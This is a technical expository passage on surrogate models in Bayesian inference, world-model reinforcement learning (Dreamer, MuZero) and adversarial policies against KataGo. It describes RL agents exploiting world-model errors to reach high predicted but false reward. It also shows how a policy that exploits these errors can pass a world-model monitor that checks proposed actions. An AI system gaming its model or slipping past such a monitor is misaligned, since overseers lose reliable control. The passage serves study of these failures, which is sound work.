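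Fresh simulator runs can expose the mistake. Papamakarios and colleagues hold the parameters fixed, draw data from both the network and the simulator, and compare the two sets. For 1,000 sound machines, the simulator would produce about 50 high readings and the network about 5. Networks that learn a posterior or a ratio do not generate data, so this comparison is not possible with them.

A common alternative check would miss the error. It draws parameters from the approximate posterior, runs the simulator on them and compares the results with the observation. Among 1,000 machines drawn from the surrogate's posterior, the simulator would produce about 598 high readings, while the surrogate predicts 582, a difference that chance could easily explain.

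### Accuracy on benchmark problems

Lueckmann, Boelts and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Simulation-Based Inference*, compared methods on ten tasks whose correct posteriors they could compute. They gave each method between 1,000 and 100,000 simulations and scored it by how often a classifier could tell its samples from correct ones. Scores range from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (always). The table shows scores Miller and colleagues list for four of these tasks at 100,000 simulations. "Rounds" means the method chose new parameters near the current posterior.

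| Task | Likelihood | Likelihood, rounds | Ratio | Ratio, rounds | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Gaussian model | 0.515 | 0.519 | 0.536 | 0.515 | 0.506 |
| Regression, 10 summary numbers | 0.545 | 0.522 | 0.751 | 0.529 | 0.559 |
| Same regression, 100 raw values | 0.951 | 0.987 | 0.777 | 0.552 | 0.607 |
| Predators and prey | 0.952 | 0.695 | 0.996 | 0.831 | 0.981 |

No method was best on every task. Running simulations in rounds helped greatly on the predator-prey task, though even the best score there, 0.695, is far from 0.5. On the raw regression data, the neural likelihood got worse with more simulations, from 0.870 at 1,000 to 0.951 at 100,000. This is probably because a likelihood network must model all 100 values, while posterior and ratio networks can learn to compress them.

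Sampling from the surrogate can also fail. Lueckmann and colleagues found that single Markov chains often got stuck in one of several peaks, and that changing the sampler improved the results considerably. *Automatic Posterior Transformation for Likelihood-free Inference* (Greenberg, Nonnenmacher and Macke, 2019) reports the same problem on a task with two crescent-shaped peaks. The network had learned the likelihood well, but the chain rarely crossed between the peaks.

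A neural likelihood's calibration can depend on the prior used to test it. Papamakarios and colleagues found that their neural likelihood for a predator-prey model was sometimes overconfident under a broad prior, which made many simulated populations die out or explode. It was reasonably calibrated when they restricted the prior to parameters that make populations rise and fall in cycles, as real ones do.

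### How surrogate error enters the posterior

*The Statistical Accuracy of Neural Posterior and Likelihood Estimation* (Frazier, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) proves how accurate a surrogate has to be. Let γ² bound the KL divergence between the true and the learned likelihood at the observed data. With n observations, the exact posterior is usually about 1/√n wide. If γ shrinks at about this rate, the surrogate's posterior narrows around the right parameters nearly as fast as the exact one. A surrogate accurate enough for 100 observations may therefore be too inaccurate for 10,000.

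Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the required number of simulations is

N ≈ n^((2β + d) / (2β)),

where d is the number of parameters plus the number of summary statistics, and β measures how smooth the likelihood is. With 5 parameters, 10 summaries, β = 10 and 1,000 observations, N is about 178,000. Ten times as many observations would need 56 times as many simulations. The formula assumes that the network learns at the best possible rate, and Frazier and colleagues know of no proof that the networks in common use do.

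The theorem also requires that the simulator can reproduce the observed summaries for some parameter value. In one example, the simulator is a time-series model whose variance cannot fall below 1. When the observed variance was set to 0.01, a neural posterior did not improve with more simulations.

Learned posteriors and learned likelihoods have similar guarantees in this theory, so Frazier and colleagues recommend learning the posterior in most cases, which avoids the MCMC step. But the comparison assumes that both are equally smooth, and sometimes the likelihood is much simpler. In one test problem of Papamakarios and colleagues, the data are Gaussian given the parameters, but the posterior has four peaks because the parameters enter through squares, and sharp edges because their prior is uniform.

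### An error budget for an emulator

Cosmologists have worked out how accurate an emulator must be for studying the earliest stars through a faint radio signal that hydrogen produced at a wavelength of 21 centimetres. Detailed simulations of this signal take hours per parameter setting, so researchers use neural emulators such as GLOBALEMU. Its developers suggested, as a rule of thumb, that the average error should be at most 10% of the measurement noise.

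Bevins, Gessey-Jones and Handley (2025), in *On the accuracy of posterior recovery with neural network emulators*, derive a limit. They assume that the signal changes linearly with the parameters near the posterior's peak, that the noise is Gaussian and independent across the N data points, and that the emulator's error hardly varies with the parameters. The posterior then keeps its shape, but its centre moves. If σ is the noise level and RMSE is the emulator's root mean squared error,

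KL(true ‖ emulated) ≤ (N / 2) (RMSE / σ)².

To keep the divergence below 1 nat with 100 data points, the error must be below 14% of the noise.

The divergence reaches this limit only if the emulator's error exactly matches the effect of changing the parameters. No other part of the error shifts the posterior. At an error of 20%, the limit is 2 nats, but if the error points in a random direction and the model has ten parameters, the expected divergence is 0.2 nats.

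Bevins and colleagues tested the limit with ARES, a simulator that runs in seconds, so they could also compute the posterior without an emulator. They recovered accurate posteriors with an emulator whose average error was about 20% of the noise. In 2023, Dorigo Jones and colleagues had reported biased posteriors with an emulator error of only 5% of the noise, and other researchers had cited that result as a reason to avoid emulators. Bevins and colleagues attribute the difference partly to how the earlier study prepared its training data.

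However, an allowance of 1 nat is generous, because it would let the estimate of one parameter move by 1.4 standard deviations. At an error of 5%, the limit is 0.125 nats, which still permits a shift of half a standard deviation. The error near the parameters that matter can also be larger than the average over test simulations.

### Carrying the surrogate's uncertainty into the posterior

Many emulators return a range of predictions. A Gaussian process, a flexible form of regression, attaches an error bar to each prediction, and an ensemble of networks gives several predictions that may differ. The simplest procedure uses only the average prediction. The review *Surrogate-Based Bayesian Inference* (2026) describes this as justified only if the emulator is highly accurate, which it says is rare in complex problems. Otherwise the posterior is biased and its uncertainty is inaccurate.

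Suppose two equally credible networks put the probability that a sound machine reads high at 0.005 and 0.05. Averaging these likelihoods gives 0.0275, which leads to a fault probability of 0.248. Roberts and colleagues recommend averaging the posteriors instead. The networks' posterior fault probabilities are 0.645 and 0.154, so this "expected posterior" is 0.40. Of all single distributions, it has the lowest average forward KL divergence from the posteriors that are possible under the emulator's uncertainty.

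A popular shortcut averages the joint probabilities p(θ, x) and then normalizes. Here it also gives 0.248, because it puts more weight on the network that assigns a higher probability to a high reading. *Neural network surrogates with uncertainty quantification for inverse problems* (2026) notes that, under suitable assumptions, both this shortcut and the plain average converge to the true posterior as the number of training runs grows.

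With few simulator runs, the shortcut can be very inaccurate, particularly when a Gaussian process emulates the log-likelihood. For example, two parameter values might have equal prior probability and the same predicted log-likelihood, but standard deviations of 0.1 and 4 nats. Averaging after exponentiation multiplies the more uncertain value's estimated likelihood by e⁸, or about 3,000, so the shortcut gives that value nearly all the probability, whereas the expected posterior gives each value one half.

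One can sample from the expected posterior by repeatedly drawing an emulator and sampling from its posterior, but each emulator needs its own chain. For Gaussian processes, even drawing a complete emulator is difficult, so Roberts and colleagues offer an approximate MCMC method. Neither approach helps if the emulator is wrong but has little uncertainty. If every network in an ensemble has learned 0.005, the expected posterior is still 0.645.

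### Going back to the simulator

Methods such as sequential neural likelihood run new simulations near the current posterior, where errors in the surrogate matter most. If the surrogate gives a posterior fault probability of 0.645, the next 1,000 simulated machines include about 355 sound ones. About 18 of these give high readings, while the surrogate predicts 2. Even a network trained on these 1,000 machines alone would typically return a fault probability between 0.13 and 0.19. However, these methods need another batch of simulations in every round and produce a surrogate tuned to one observation. They also run few simulations in any region to which the current surrogate wrongly assigns low probability.

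Delayed-acceptance MCMC can remove the surrogate's error entirely, if the true likelihood is computable after a run. The surrogate screens each proposed move, and the simulator runs only for moves that pass. A second test then corrects for the surrogate. Writing s for the surrogate's joint probability and p for the true one, it accepts a move from θ to θ′ with probability

min( 1, p(θ′) s(θ) / ( p(θ) s(θ′) ) ).

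Suppose a slow calculation gives the true probabilities, 0.9 and 0.05, and each step proposes switching between "fault" and "no fault". A move from "fault" to "no fault" passes the screen with probability 0.55 and then always passes the second test. The reverse move always passes the screen but passes the second test with probability 0.1. In the long run, the chain spends 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.55) = 0.154 of its steps at "fault". This is the correct proportion, although the surrogate implies 0.645.

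This exactness takes a lot of computing time. Even if the surrogate rejects nine moves in ten, a chain of 100,000 steps needs 10,000 simulator runs, which take more than a year at an hour each. Coverage matters here too, because the simulator is never run on an explanation to which the surrogate gives probability 0.

When running the simulator does not yield a likelihood, an older method called synthetic likelihood can approximate one by simulating a new batch of data at every MCMC step and fitting a Gaussian to it. This restricts the likelihood to a Gaussian shape. In the example with 1,000 observations, Frazier and colleagues calculate that synthetic likelihood needs more simulations than a neural likelihood once the chain exceeds about 6,000 steps.

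None of these remedies corrects errors in how the simulator models the machine. In 2001, Kennedy and O'Hagan proposed to address such errors by modeling real measurements as the sum of the simulator's output, a discrepancy term and noise, and inferring the discrepancy along with the parameters. If a sensor is loose, the discrepancy term could account for some of the mismatch that would otherwise distort the fault probability.

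However, the data often cannot separate the discrepancy from the parameters. Suppose the simulator predicts a vibration equal to the shaft's imbalance, and many readings average 5. If the priors are centered on zero, with a standard deviation of 3 for the imbalance and 1 for the discrepancy, the estimated imbalance is 4.5 with a standard deviation of 0.95, and more readings will not reduce that uncertainty. Roberts and colleagues add that learning the emulator and the parameters jointly, as Kennedy and O'Hagan do, can give counterintuitive results when the model is wrong, because the real measurements also alter the emulator. Many researchers therefore train the emulator on simulator runs alone.

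### What the simulator's code still explains

The parameters keep their meaning when a surrogate replaces the simulator. "Infection rate" is still the input with that name in the simulator's code, unlike a latent variable learned by a network. The code also still defines the correct posterior, and anyone can run it to test a particular explanation.

A neural likelihood, however, leaves out the steps between cause and observation. The weighted samples in the particle-physics study were complete simulator runs, but a sample obtained with a neural likelihood contains only the parameters, so seeing how they could produce the data takes a new run. The surrogate can also become outdated. If an engineer corrects the simulated sensor, a reader of the code will expect different fault probabilities, but the system will return the old ones until someone retrains the network.

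A reader can still predict a decision if tests have put a bound on the surrogate's error. If the other numbers are correct, the controller leaves the machine running after one high reading as long as the surrogate puts the probability that a sound machine reads high above 0.0091. The true probability is 0.05, so the surrogate's value can be too low by a factor of five without changing the decision. An engineer can check that value with one query to the network. With ten continuous parameters, there are too many settings to check them all, and confidence in the prediction depends on how densely someone has run the real simulator around the posterior.

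## Policies trained inside a world model that act without it

The methods so far all produce a probability of a fault, which the controller compares with 0.5. A policy network can replace both steps by mapping the reading directly to "stop" or "keep running". Engineers often train such a network inside a world model, a generative model that also takes actions as input and predicts how the machine will respond. In *World Models*, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) credit Ha and Schmidhuber with showing in 2018 that an agent could learn entirely within simulations from such a model. After training, the agent may not need the simulations.

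### Background and decision-time planning

In decision-time planning, the agent uses the world model to compare actions each time it chooses one. Alver and Precup (2022), in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as a computation whose output is one action for the current state. The agent usually runs the model forward from that state, estimates how well each action would turn out, and then discards the estimates. MuZero works this way, searching through possible moves before making one.

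In background planning, the agent uses simulated experience to improve a stored policy or value estimates for many states in advance. Choosing an action then takes only a quick query. This suits machines that must respond fast, but the agent uses the world model only before the decision arises.

### How Dreamer trains a policy

Dreamer is a prominent family of agents that plan in the background. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes its third version, DreamerV3. It combines a world model with an actor, which is the policy network, and a critic, which estimates future reward.

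| Part | What it computes | Runs during a real decision |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence model | Memory h_t, from the previous memory, latent state and action | Yes |
| Encoder | Latent state z_t, from h_t and the observation | Yes |
| Dynamics predictor | A prediction of z_t from h_t alone | No |
| Reward predictor | Reward r_t | No |
| Continue predictor | Whether the episode continues, c_t | No |
| Decoder | A reconstruction of the observation | No |
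| Actor | Action a_t, from h_t and z_t | Yes |
| Critic | Expected future reward, from h_t and z_t | No |

The world model is trained much like a variational autoencoder, except that the dynamics predictor supplies the prior and the loss includes a term for predicting reward. The KL penalty mostly trains the predictor to match the encoder. It also trains the encoder, with a tenth of the weight, to produce latent states that are easier to predict. To prevent posterior collapse, DreamerV3 uses free bits with a threshold of 1 nat.

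The actor then practises on imagined trajectories. Each starts from a state the agent encountered in reality. At each step, the actor chooses an action, the sequence model updates the memory, the dynamics predictor draws the next latent state without an observation, and the reward predictor estimates its reward. The trajectory ends after about 15 steps. This process needs no images, so DreamerV2, the previous version, could simulate 2,500 trajectories in parallel on one graphics processor, according to *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020).

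To judge an imagined action, Dreamer computes a λ-return, working backwards from the end of the trajectory:

R_t = r_{t+1} + γ c_{t+1} [ (1 − λ) v(s_{t+1}) + λ R_{t+1} ].

Here, s is the state, made up of h and z, and v(s) is the critic's estimate of the reward still to come. At the last imagined step, R equals v, which accounts for rewards beyond the end of the trajectory. The discount γ is 0.997, and λ, usually 0.95, sets how much the return relies on the imagined rewards instead of the critic.

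Suppose a machine earns 1 for each hour it runs, and a breakdown costs 20 and ends the episode. In one imagined trajectory the actor keeps the machine running, and it breaks down in the third hour. The critic values the states after the first and second hours at 10 and 8. Without discounting, the returns are:

- from the third hour: −20
- from the second hour: 1 + 0.05 × 8 + 0.95 × (−20) = −17.6
- from the first hour: 1 + 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × (−17.6) = −15.2

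If the critic valued the starting state at 10, the trajectory's return was 25.2 lower than expected, so training makes the actor less likely to keep running a machine in that state. With λ = 0, the return from the first hour would be 1 + 10 = 11, and the imagined breakdown would not yet affect that choice.

DreamerV3 learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings. Hafner and colleagues trained agents in Minecraft without human examples, and every agent found diamonds.

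### One real decision

When a new reading arrives, the sequence model updates the memory from the previous state and action. The encoder combines the memory with the reading to produce a latent state. The actor takes the memory and the latent state and returns a probability for each action, and the agent samples one. Hafner and colleagues write that DreamerV3 acts "without lookahead planning". The dynamics and reward predictors do not run, so the agent never compares the predicted consequences of stopping with those of continuing.

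A network may still learn to look ahead within its own layers. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies planning that emerges in an agent without an explicit world model. But such planning relies on what the policy has learned in its weights, and an engineer cannot find that out by reading the world model.

### Changing the prior after training

Suppose engineers train a shutdown policy inside the original fault detector, with a prior fault probability of 0.01. The policy receives one reading and loses a point for stopping a sound machine or leaving a faulty one running. Most simulated machines with high readings are sound, so the policy learns to leave the machine running after a high reading.

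The plant's machines then age, and an engineer changes the prior in the model to 0.10.

| After a high reading | Prior 0.01 | Prior 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Model's probability of a fault | 0.154 | 0.667 |
| Controller that computes this probability | Keeps running | Stops |
| Policy trained with the prior at 0.01 | Keeps running | Keeps running |

Anyone who reads the edited model will wrongly predict a shutdown. If the new prior is correct, the old policy makes 100 mistakes per 1,000 machines, while a policy that stops the machine after every high reading would make 55. The policy improves only when the engineers retrain it on machines simulated with the new prior.

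Changing the reward doesn't immediately change the policy either. If leaving a faulty machine running loses ten points instead of one, stopping becomes the better choice whenever the probability of a fault exceeds 0.09. The original model's fault probability of 0.154 would then justify a shutdown, but the policy would keep the machine running. In *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, Oh (2026) lists one advantage of world models as being able to serve new goals without relearning how the environment works. A policy trained for the old goal still has to be retrained or replaced. Similarly, auditing the model can show that the prior and the reward are right, but not what the policy learned from them.

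Agents like Dreamer are an exception because their actors take the model's latent state as input, so changing the encoder or the sequence model changes what the actor receives. In the fault detector, this would be like giving the policy the model's probability of a fault instead of the reading. Changing the prior would then raise the policy's input after a high reading from 0.154 to 0.667. But the policy received only 0.154 and 0.001 during training, so its response to 0.667 would depend on how its weights extrapolate. The edit might change the action, but not necessarily to the best action under the edited model.

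*Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Burchi, Dharejo and Timofte, 2026) reports an experiment in which agents explore a maze, seeing only the nearby cells, and must keep returning to coloured targets. During each test episode, the method updates the world model on what the agent has just seen and retrains the actor and critic inside the updated model. The table gives scores on the largest two-dimensional maze for three types of world model.

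| World model | No updates | Model only | Model, actor and critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 46.2 | 47.8 | 185.0 |
| TWISTER | 72.0 | 50.2 | 240.1 |
| R2I | 171.6 | 158.5 | 244.3 |

Updating only the world model barely helped DreamerV3 and made the other two agents worse. Burchi and colleagues explain that the latent states shifted and the actor and critic could not adapt to them.

### Model exploitation

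The actor learns to do whatever earns a high predicted reward, which can include reaching states where the world model is wrong. This is called model exploitation. Suppose the actor sets a machine's load, and the average hourly profit is the load percentage divided by 10, minus 100 times the probability of a breakdown. The plant has records for loads of 60% and 80% but none for 100%, where the model underestimates the risk.

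| Load | True breakdown probability | True profit | Model's breakdown probability | Predicted profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.01 | 5 | 0.01 | 5 |
| 80% | 0.02 | 6 | 0.02 | 6 |
| 100% | 0.10 | 0 | 0.03 | 7 |

A fully trained actor chooses 100% and earns nothing. An actor whose training stopped early, when it still preferred 80%, would earn 6.

This can happen even if the model is not optimistic in general. If 100 actions are all worth 5 and the model's estimates have independent Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will be about 7.5 on average. Choosing the action with the highest estimate therefore tends to select an overestimate. Errors also compound over long trajectories, which Zidan and colleagues list among the field's persistent challenges.

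Alver and Precup call a model "performance-contrasting" for a pair of policies if the policy that does at least as well in the model does no better in reality. The load model is performance-contrasting for the policies that always choose 80% and 100%. Alver and Precup prove that if a model is performance-contrasting for a policy improved by a single step in the model and one optimized fully in it, the single-step policy does at least as well in reality.

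Decision-time planning can also exploit a model's errors, and a planner using this model would choose 100% too. Once an engineer corrects the breakdown probability, the planner switches to 80% at its next decision, but the trained actor keeps choosing 100% because the error's effect is stored in its weights.

Some features of Dreamer limit the problem. DreamerV2 holds the world model fixed while the actor learns, so the actor cannot change the model to make it predict higher rewards. DreamerV3 also keeps acting in the real environment during training. An actor that tried a load of 100% would cause real breakdowns, and the model would learn from them.

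Agents that learn only from recorded data get no such correction. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presents one such agent, Dreamer 4. Its policy begins by imitating recorded human players. Later training adds a penalty proportional to KL(policy ‖ imitation policy), which is large when the policy favours actions that the imitation policy rarely takes. If operators chose a load of 100% once in 1,000 decisions and the imitation policy matched them, a policy that always chose it would have a divergence of 6.9 nats. Dreamer 4 also avoids training its dynamics on recordings selected for success, because they would make its predictions too optimistic.

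Other researchers restrict where the policy can train. *Dream to Remember* (2026) does not train a reward model inside one robot world model because the world model is not accurate enough for policy optimization. *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026) teaches Dreamer-type agents to estimate when their imagined futures are unreliable. Filtering imagined experience by this estimate improved performance on all three control tasks tested, by up to 23%.

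### What computes the action in recent agents

Dreamer 4 learned Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded play without acting in the game during training. Its world model is a transformer that stays frozen while the policy trains on imagined play. In 1,000 one-hour test episodes, the agent made an iron pickaxe in 29% and obtained a diamond in 0.7%. It was the first agent trained only on recorded data to obtain diamonds. An imitation policy built on Gemma 3, a model pretrained on text and images, made the pickaxe in 11%.

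A small policy network computes Dreamer 4's actions from the transformer's features. The world model therefore helps represent the current scene, but the agent does not need to simulate the future to act. In a separate test, a person completed 14 of 16 short tasks inside the world model, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. Even so, the agent rarely reached a diamond, which takes experienced players about 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. A policy trained in a model that predicts short interactions well may still fail at a long task.

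*Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses the same type of world model both to plan during play and to train a policy that acts without it. In the game Flappy Bird, an optimizer proposes sequences of actions, the model predicts their results, and the agent takes the first action of the best sequence before searching again. The agent reached the limit of 100 pipes in all ten test games. For the Atari game Boxing, the researchers trained an actor on fights simulated by the model, and the actor alone chooses moves from what it observes. It averaged 77.4 points and improved on its imitation-trained starting point in all three training runs. Correcting a predicted collision in Flappy Bird could change the agent's next move, but correcting a predicted punch in Boxing would change the actor's moves only after retraining.

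Li and colleagues also trained Boxing policies inside two models that predict a single next state instead of a distribution. These policies improved at first, then lost much of the gain as training continued, and finished with averages of 40.8 and −35.2. Model exploitation could explain this pattern. Li and colleagues suggest that models which predict a distribution may also have an advantage because they preserve alternative futures useful for learning, such as an opponent's different possible moves.

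Speed is one reason to accept a separately trained policy. In a block-pushing task, planning with Li and colleagues' model took about ten seconds per decision on a powerful graphics processor.

In the method of Burchi and colleagues, the actor still computes each action, but training continues throughout the episode, by default with one update per step. Changes in the model can therefore affect the agent's behaviour within the same episode. On the largest three-dimensional maze, the method raised the R2I agent's score from 42.0 to 54.1; a person scored 67.7. Each episode took about 40 minutes to run.

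The policy can also be an ordinary program. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent, Codex running GPT-6 Astra, the source code of an environment. The agent used the code to write a policy, then revised it using feedback or recorded data. Across several benchmarks, these policies matched or outperformed conventional reinforcement learning with far less experience. At test time the program alone chooses the action, without calling the language model.

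With this approach, people can read both the model and the policy, but the two are still separate, so editing the model's code would not change the policy. For the fault detector, the policy might be one line of code that keeps the machine running whatever the reading. An engineer who changed the prior could see at once that this line does not use it.

### Predicting the consequences of a proposed action

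The world model can still predict the result of the policy's next action before the machine carries it out. Suppose the old shutdown policy selects "keep running" after a high reading. The edited model gives a fault probability of 0.667, so a monitor that uses the model could stop the machine or call an operator. Edits to the model then affect behaviour again, because the monitor uses it at every decision. If the model has a decoder, it can also turn predicted states into images for a person to inspect.

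Li and colleagues tested a related use on a robot that places a mug on a plate. They varied an existing policy's action sequences with random noise to produce 50 candidates in each of 50 scenes. Their world model predicted where each candidate would end, and the robot carried out the one with the predicted result closest to an image of the goal. It succeeded 46% of the time. When a simulator supplied the true end states, success rose only to 54%, because some sequences completed the task but ended far from the goal image. A monitor therefore needs a good measure of success as well as accurate predictions.

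*Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model When Conditioned on Tutorials* (2026) evaluates WebDreamer, a method that uses a world model to choose an agent's actions on a computer. WebDreamer simulates each of three proposed actions three times, scores the predicted outcomes and carries out the action with the highest average score. The paper reports that the world model added little for agents that already had tutorials.

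Engineers can also use a world model's predictions to test a policy before deploying it. *DreamTest* (2026) adapts a Dreamer-type model to imitate a trained agent's actions and predict whether the agent would fail in a given environment. Testers can then search for dangerous conditions without running every case in reality.

These checks are weakest where the policy has exploited the model's errors. If the actor proposes a load of 100%, the original world model predicts a profit of 7 and the monitor approves. A model trained on other data, or updated since the policy was trained, is more likely to catch the mistake. An estimate of the model's reliability can also help. In a maze where researchers had changed two rooms, the agent in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* raised an alarm in both, while ordinary DreamerV3 raised none.

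Predictions also become less reliable further into the future. In Burchi and colleagues' largest three-dimensional maze, the R2I model's error grew rapidly after about 20 steps unless the model learned during the episode. A monitor is therefore more likely to detect a harmful next action than a series of reasonable-looking actions that leads to harm much later.

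## How much search at decision time ties actions to the model

Unlike a trained policy, a planner can respond to a corrected world model at its next decision. But no planner can examine every possible future. A machine with three load settings, adjusted once an hour, has more than 280 billion possible schedules for one day. Practical planners therefore use neural networks to pick which futures to examine and to estimate what happens beyond the point where the search stops, and those networks can weaken the link between the model and the action.

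### How MuZero chooses an action

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which combines tree search with a learned world model. MuZero matched AlphaZero, an earlier program that searches with the exact rules, at Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), and set records for average performance on 57 Atari games.

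MuZero has three networks:

- The representation network converts past observations into a hidden state.
- The dynamics network takes a hidden state and an action, and returns a reward and the next hidden state.
- The prediction network takes a hidden state and returns a probability P(a) for each action a and an estimate v of future reward. These two outputs serve as the policy network and the value network.

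The search builds a tree of imagined futures, adding one state per simulation. Each simulation starts at the current state and repeatedly takes the action with the highest score:

score(a) = Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a)).

Q(a) is the average return the search has found so far after action a, and N(a) is the number of times it has tried a. N is the total for all actions in that state, and c starts at 1.25 and grows slowly. When a simulation reaches an untried action, the dynamics network computes the resulting state and the value network scores it. The algorithm then updates Q for every action on the path. After 800 simulations in board games, or 50 in Atari, MuZero samples its real action with probabilities proportional to N(a).

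Suppose a policy network has learned to keep a machine running after a high reading. Engineers then correct the world model so that stopping is worth 0.6 and continuing 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. An untried action starts with Q = 0, so the search tries stopping the machine only when the other term in that action's score is large enough.

| Policy network's probability of stopping | Simulations before the search tries stopping |
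|---|---|
| 0.20 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 98 |
| 0.01 | about 1,600 |

If the probability is 0.05, a search of 800 simulations finds that stopping is better, and about 58% of its visits go to that action. If the probability is 0.01, the search ends without trying the stop action, and the machine keeps running as it did before the correction. The planner misses the better action much as an importance sampler misses an explanation that its network never proposes.

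Training can raise such a low probability. The policy network learns to match the search's visit counts, the value network learns to predict later rewards, and MuZero adds random noise to the policy's probabilities so that the search sometimes tries neglected actions. Each round of search improves the networks that guide the next one. After training, a correction to the model can change the chosen action only through a search that the existing policy network still guides.

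### A world model without readable states

MuZero's model would be difficult to correct by hand. Its training compares predicted rewards, values and policies with their targets over five imagined steps. The loss doesn't require the hidden state to match the real state or to contain enough information to reconstruct the observation. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the agent is free to "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics that lead to most accurate planning".

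For example, if a worn bearing and a cracked casing cost the plant the same amount at every load and call for the same response, the model can represent both with one hidden state. Its plans would be just as good, but an engineer could not tell from the model which part to replace.

In the fault detector, a wrong decision gives a reward of −1. After a high reading, a perfect model of this kind would predict a reward of −0.154 for continuing and −0.846 for stopping. The posterior probability of a fault is therefore 0.154, but the prior and the sensor's error rates need not appear in the network, so an engineer who learned that faults had become ten times as common would have no fault rate to update there.

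MuZero's model of a board game need not match the real rules closely. The program rules out illegal moves only at the current position. Deeper in the tree, it relies on the policy network having learned to avoid them, and the search can continue past the end of the game.

Dreamer's world model has a decoder that turns hidden states into images. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) tested a similar addition to MuZero in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Training the model to reconstruct observations made it slightly more accurate but did not change the overall pattern of their results. Adding a decoder may therefore do little harm to performance, but the images do not explain how the network computes the next state.

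### What search contributes to performance

In their main experiments, Hamrick and colleagues separated three uses of search: computing the targets from which the policy network learns, choosing actions during training, and choosing actions in the final test. The eight tasks included Atari games, simulated robots, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and Go on a 9-by-9 board. Scores in the table are scaled so that a randomly initialized policy gets 0% and the full version of MuZero gets 100%.

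| Learning targets | Actions in training | Actions in the test | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of the model | Policy network | Policy network | 46.7% |
| Search | Policy network | Policy network | 68.5% |
| One step of the model | Search | Policy network | 66.7% |
| Search | Search | Policy network | 90.3% |
| Search | Search | Search | 100% |

An agent that searched throughout training and then acted from its policy network alone kept about 90% of the full agent's score. So on most of these tasks, a good score does not show that the agent uses its model to choose actions. Searching only two steps ahead during training gave reasonable results, even in Sokoban and Go.

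Search in the final test strongly helped in only two tasks, 9-by-9 Go and Acrobot (swinging up a two-jointed pendulum). Schrittwieser and colleagues had found a similar contrast. In full-sized Go, MuZero kept improving with searches up to 100 times as long as those in training, whereas in Atari the gains levelled off at around 100 simulations and the policy network already played well without search.

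Hamrick and colleagues also replaced the learned model with the true simulator. With MuZero's usual search, this raised the median score by only about two percentage points. When they switched to breadth-first search, which examines every action in turn without consulting the policy network, performance collapsed even though every predicted transition was correct.

In Sokoban, the agent has five possible actions, so breadth-first search with five simulations tries each action once. The agent then takes the action whose resulting state has the highest estimated value. This did much worse than following the policy network. Hamrick and colleagues infer that the value network makes larger errors after actions that the policy rarely takes. Breadth-first search exploits these errors, much as an actor exploits errors in a world model.

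These results describe agents from 2020, and in later work search at decision time matters more in some settings. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, trained MuZero on two control tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and on the Atari game Breakout. Planning did substantially better than the policy network throughout training on all three. They also cite a 2021 improvement to MuZero's planning that gave strong play in Go with only two or four simulations per move. The flow-based agent that played Flappy Bird in the previous section chose every action by planning. However, *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* notes that agents with no explicit world model have outperformed MuZero in Sokoban. The value of search depends on the task, on how much the policy network has already learned from search, and on the accuracy of the model.

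### Why the search stays close to the policy

He and colleagues measured that accuracy by taking every possible sequence of four or eight actions for each state and comparing the total reward that MuZero's model predicted with the true total. The less likely the agent was to take a sequence, the larger the error. Errors also grew with sequence length, even for the agent's own behaviour. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models saved early in training were poor at evaluating the better policies that the same agent learned later.

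Planning can miss the best policy if that policy differs greatly from the one that gathered the data, because the model may not predict that it is good. Searching longer with the same model will not help.

To isolate the model's contribution, He and colleagues removed the value network and scored each leaf by simulating random actions from it. They then replaced the policy network's probabilities with equal ones, so that the search could explore freely. In Lunar Lander and Breakout, this search failed completely. With the policy network restored, planning improved on the policy in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but by much less than planning with the true model did. In Breakout, planning brought no improvement, which suggests that the full agent's gain there came mainly from the value network.

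In Cart Pole, He and colleagues also checked the paths the search took. A search guided by the policy network stayed closer to familiar actions and made smaller prediction errors than an unguided search. The policy network therefore saves time and also keeps the search where the model is reliable.

This creates a dilemma for anyone who wants actions to follow the model. In the earlier load example, the plant has no records at 100% load, so the model wrongly predicts that 100% is best. A search that gives the policy network little influence will choose 100%. If the search stays close to the policy instead, it will probably avoid this mistake, but it will also tend to ignore a correct entry for 100% that an engineer adds later.

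### Go programs that search with exact rules

In Go, a program can avoid errors in its world model by applying the rules exactly. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, does this. Like AlphaZero, it learns by playing against itself and guides its search with a policy network and a value network. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent specifically to defeat KataGo, with about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo itself.

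The adversary won 97.3% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. The adversary loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by exploiting a particular blind spot.

In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it completely. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary forms a small group, lets KataGo surround it, and then surrounds KataGo's ring of stones from outside. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but does not take them. Wang and colleagues found that KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and that this estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture.

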